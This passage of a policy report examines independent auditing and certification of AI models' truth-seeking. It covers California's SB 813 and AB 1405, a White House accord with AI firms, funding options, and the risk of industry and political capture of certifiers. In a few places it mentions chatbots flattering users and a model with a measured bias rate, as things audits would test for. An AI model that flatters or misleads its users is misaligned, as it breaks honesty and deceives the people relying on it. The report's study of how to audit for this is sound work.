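- It decided how much data to share. Here it was fairly generous, since it twice invited the researchers back after a planned two-day visit, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts when they pointed out gaps.

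METR stands by its report's conclusions, but says in a footnote that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

That access seems more important than the credits, because a foundation could have paid for the computing but couldn't have supplied the transcripts. Even an evaluator that refuses every fee can depend on a company's goodwill for its next investigation. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the terms and suggests that the law should force companies to let investigators in after serious incidents. The commenter's model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US.

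METR regularly uses donated computing in its work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports the theft of credits that an unnamed model developer had supplied to METR for free.

Tests of truth-seeking would usually need much less help from developers. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts ten times on each of ten models, and each exchange uses 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the 200 million tokens would cost $4,000, which a small charity could pay as an ordinary customer without asking permission. Human graders would cost more, but they don't depend on the developer either. A verifier would face METR's difficulty only if it needed internal records, for instance to find out whether a company left out its worst results.

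### Laws and pledges in 2026

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Applicants will have to show they are qualified and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that consider factors such as conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

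This is accreditation, one of the four jobs an outside body can do. The state will look at an applicant's methods, but the law doesn't provide for certifying a method separately, and it doesn't endorse any AI system. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

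The bill's first version would have given developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That protection would have made even a careless certifier's certificate worth having, perhaps more so than a careful one's. Legislators also dropped a state commission that, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains, would have written the assessment standards itself.

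AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises its main provisions:

- The state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.
- Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while they are working on the audit.
- They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
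- Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

An earlier version of the law barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention this rule. An auditor could apparently join the company immediately after signing the report, unless the general rule on relationships prevented it.

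Illinois requires third-party audits, while Virginia's SB 384 only orders a study. A June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to which all of these report (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an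 invitation to the companies to police themselves. The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, but the audits have no completion date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### Extending these schemes to truth-seeking

All of these measures concern safety or compliance with the law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both California laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a chatbot flatters its users is therefore a covered audit only if another state law makes the company legally responsible for flattery. The White House accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Grok's developer has promised to hire an auditor under the accord, but that auditor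 is not required to investigate where the 20.4% bias rate came from.

An early version of SB 813 listed "malign persuasion" among the risks that certifiers had to address, a category that might have included models that mislead people for gain.

A legislature could extend the schemes by making truth-seeking a legal duty. The schemes would then cover audits of truth-seeking, but the state would have to define the term, with the same difficulties as in the federal purchasing rule. A narrower law could apply only to the claims companies make about their own models. A developer that advertised its model as unbiased would have to publish the test behind the claim and let an accredited verifier check it. This seems safer because the state would enforce accuracy in advertising without deciding how a model should answer.

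Either law would also need certified methods for auditors to use, and auditors with different skills. Someone who is good at finding security holes may know little about wording survey questions. Conflict-of-interest rules would also have to cover political ties. SB 813's criteria could cover those ties, but they single out only financial relationships and relationships with the company under assessment.

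If lawmakers widened AB 1405's definition of "covered audit" to include truth-seeking, the bill's ban on unregistered auditors might apply to a university that tested chatbots for a consumer group. The state would then have some control over who may report that a chatbot is biased. SB 813 defines an auditor as someone working on behalf of a third party, so under similar wording a newspaper that ran its own test would probably be exempt. An explicit exemption for published research would be safer.

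### Who could pay

SB 813 lets evaluators take market-rate fees from the developer they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators still have an incentive to report favourably so that the developer stays a client. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract after a favourable report, but only a 50% chance after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then reduces the evaluator's expected income next year by $200,000, even though neither year's contract mentions results.

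Companies could instead pay into a common fund, which would hire the evaluators. The board that oversees US financial auditors gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so no single company can punish it by withholding payment. A voluntary AI fund would offer less protection, because a developer could stop paying after a bad report. Even the people running a compulsory fund might hesitate to report findings that embarrassed the whole industry.

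The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pool fees from companies that opted in, and assign auditors to audits, so those companies would no longer choose their own. This addresses the renewal problem better than SB 813 does, but only for companies that join. A company with something to hide would presumably stay out unless large buyers insisted on membership.

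Philanthropic funding frees evaluators from having to please customers, and it is more practical for truth-seeking tests than for safety audits because the tests cost less. But donors have their own opinions, and some may own shares in AI companies. Grants also run out, which is a problem for a benchmark that has to be run every year to be useful.

Governments can fund testing that no customer would pay for, and they can get unusual access to models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give the evaluators versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But the US government also buys these models, so it isn't a third party in the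 sense used here. It also has views on the political questions that a bias test would include.

Even a modest public scheme costs a fair amount. California estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

| Who pays | Main strength | Main pressure on the evaluator |
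|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | Money is available now | Keeping the client |
| A pooled industry fund | No single company controls the fee | Protecting the industry as a whole |
| A federal clearinghouse | Developers don't choose their auditors | Political control of the clearinghouse, and companies that opt out |
| Philanthropy | No customers to please | Donors' opinions, and grants that end |
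| Government | Steady funding and good access | Officials who want particular findings |

Several foundations with different politics could probably fund all of a common benchmark that tests publicly available products. Checks on internal records cost more and require the developer's cooperation, so a pooled fund with neutrally assigned certifiers looks better for those.

### Capture by industry

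A developer usually wants a test that is easy to pass or a certificate that sounds broader than it is, and it can get either by influencing the rules before any audit begins. SB 813 requires the state to convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that nobody else does, and rival companies may notice when one of them argues for a rule that favors itself. They are less likely to object to a weak standard that suits them all.

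The law's standard of independence also narrowed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* describes an earlier version that would have made independence from the AI industry a criterion for judging applicants. The criterion in the final text is independence from the party being assessed. An organisation that earned all its income from five AI companies might therefore qualify to assess a sixth, even though it would have good reason to avoid a reputation for being strict.

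Audit firms also have an interest, because every audit requirement creates work for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would benefit from a rule favouring accredited firms. The criticism is still sound, because two companies could satisfy the accord with audits of very different quality. BABL AI, another audit firm, testified in favour of AB 1405. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, as the bill's source.

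OpenAI supported both of the California laws, but the Business Software Alliance, to which it belongs, opposed them, arguing that a separate state regime could add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. A developer's support for a scheme is a reason to ask what the scheme would stop that developer from doing, though that support doesn't show that the scheme is weak.

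A scheme can also fail the public without anyone capturing it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Miranda Bogen, its chief technologist, told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits, so mistakes in them may be hard to undo.

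### Capture by political interests

A company wants its own model to pass, but a government or party may want its opponents' favourite model to fail, or certain answers to count as biased. Conflict-of-interest rules written for industry do little to prevent political interference, because an official can pressure a certifier without owning any shares.

Evans and colleagues warned of this kind of capture in 2021. The objection to their proposal was that it would create a "ministry of truth", after the propaganda department in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On this view, good intentions and careful procedures at the start offer little protection. Once a body can decide which statements an AI system may make, everyone who wants to control those statements has a reason to take it over, and some of them will eventually run the government.

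A body that certifies only test methods has much less of this power, but it still has some because it must decide which questions are disputed. Suppose it treats a question as open when at least 30% of each party's voters support each answer. A new board then lowers the threshold to 15%, and several settled questions about vaccines become "contested", although the body has made no statement about vaccines. Models that report the evidence accurately now lose points for failing to present both sides.

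Political appointees could also approve tests only on topics where they think AI is slanted against them. Or they could leave the criteria alone and process applications from unfriendly universities very slowly.

Outsiders could check a certifier for such bias with a flip test. They would submit two test methods that are identical except that one contains questions loaded in favour of the left and the other contains questions loaded equally in favour of the right. A fair certifier should reject both, and one that approved either would need to explain why. Outsiders could run this test without settling the underlying political dispute.

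The Federation of American Scientists thinks the political risk has grown because Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It cites *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, among others. It proposes that agencies oversee private auditors. That may not protect tests of truth-seeking enough from political influence, because whoever controlled the clearinghouse could still decide which auditors to accredit.

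### Whether several certifiers are safer than one

Evans and colleagues propose having several competing or decentralised bodies, so that no one can control the standard by capturing just one. Forethought similarly calls for politically varied checkers.

The effect depends on how many certificates a test needs. Suppose there are five certifiers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is

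1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

compared with 10% for a single body. If one certificate is enough, more certifiers make it more likely that a bad test can get one. If a test needs approval from three of the five, the chance that enough of them are captured falls to about 0.9%. The remedy therefore works well for majorities and badly for individual certificates. The figures also assume that the bodies are independent, and five certifiers with the same main funder would be much closer to one.

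Applicants can exploit honest mistakes as well. If each of five certifiers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a flawed method, an applicant who tries all five has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). Developers could then choose whichever certified method made their model look best.

Evidence from other industries suggests a serious risk that certifiers competing for customers will become lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third large rating agency gained market share, the two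 established agencies gave companies higher ratings that were worse at predicting default.

In both cases, the party under assessment chose and paid the assessor. If certifiers got their money from elsewhere and competed for readers' trust, they would have less reason to be lenient towards developers, but they might be tempted to please their readers instead. A conservative certifier and a progressive one could each approve tests that favoured their own side, and people on each side could then cite different scores.

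Approval from two certifiers with opposed politics would be stronger evidence that a test is even-handed than approval from either alone. But requiring both approvals would be slow, and some good tests would fail because one side didn't want the results.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

**Random assignment.** The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half the plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams re-measure the pollution at some of those plants. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80%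 less likely than those chosen by the plants to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and re-checks. A second team can re-measure a pollution reading or recalculate a MASK score. Re-checks would help less with judgements about whether a topic is contested, because there is no true value to check them against. Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and few organisations have much practice at it.

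A certifier could publish its criteria before it accepts applications, and later publish every decision, including refusals, so that applicants who shop around for a lenient certifier leave a record. Medical trials provide some evidence for setting criteria publicly in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their planned outcomes in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the difference fits the idea that a public plan makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

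Governments don't always accept this discipline. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the US government had not published its voluntary framework for frontier AI. The next month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. There may be security reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret, but it is hard to think of a comparable reason to hide the rules a government uses to judge political bias.

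Financial auditing has long had conflict-of-interest rules. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress barred audit firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and required a one-year gap before audit team members could take certain senior jobs at a client. Researchers still disagree about how much consulting fees had damaged audits, so the evidence for these rules is weaker than for the Gujarat package. But the rules cost little, and a truth-seeking scheme could easily bar a firm from certifying a sycophancy test while advising developers on how to score well.

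**Politically mixed boards.** The US Federal Election Commission has six seats. No party may hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes. This makes it hard for one party to use the commission against the other, but it also often leads to deadlock. For a certifier, deadlock is probably less harmful than capture, because people can still use and criticise an uncertified test. But members chosen for their party may defend that party in every vote, and two parties can agree to ignore a bias they share.

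Certification bodies normally allow appeals, but there seems to be little evidence on whether appeals prevent capture. Appeals also tend to favour applicants. A company that is refused a certificate has the motive and the money to appeal, while nobody in particular loses when a certifier approves a weak test. Letting any outsider challenge a certificate, and requiring a published answer by a fixed date, would correct some of that imbalance.

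| Safeguard | Mainly guards against | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with central payment and re-checks | Industry | Strong, from one field experiment |
| Published methods and decisions | Both | Moderate, from a before-and-after comparison |
| Conflict rules | Industry | Mixed |
| Politically mixed boards | Politics | Practical experience, including frequent deadlock |
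| Appeals open to outsiders | Both | Little |

The evidence for the safeguards against political capture is weaker than the evidence for those against industry capture. This is partly because researchers can catch a lenient auditor by re-measuring a chimney's emissions, but have no equivalent way to detect a politically biased one. The flip test of the certifier would be an attempt at such a method, and outsiders could run it for little more than the cost of two applications.
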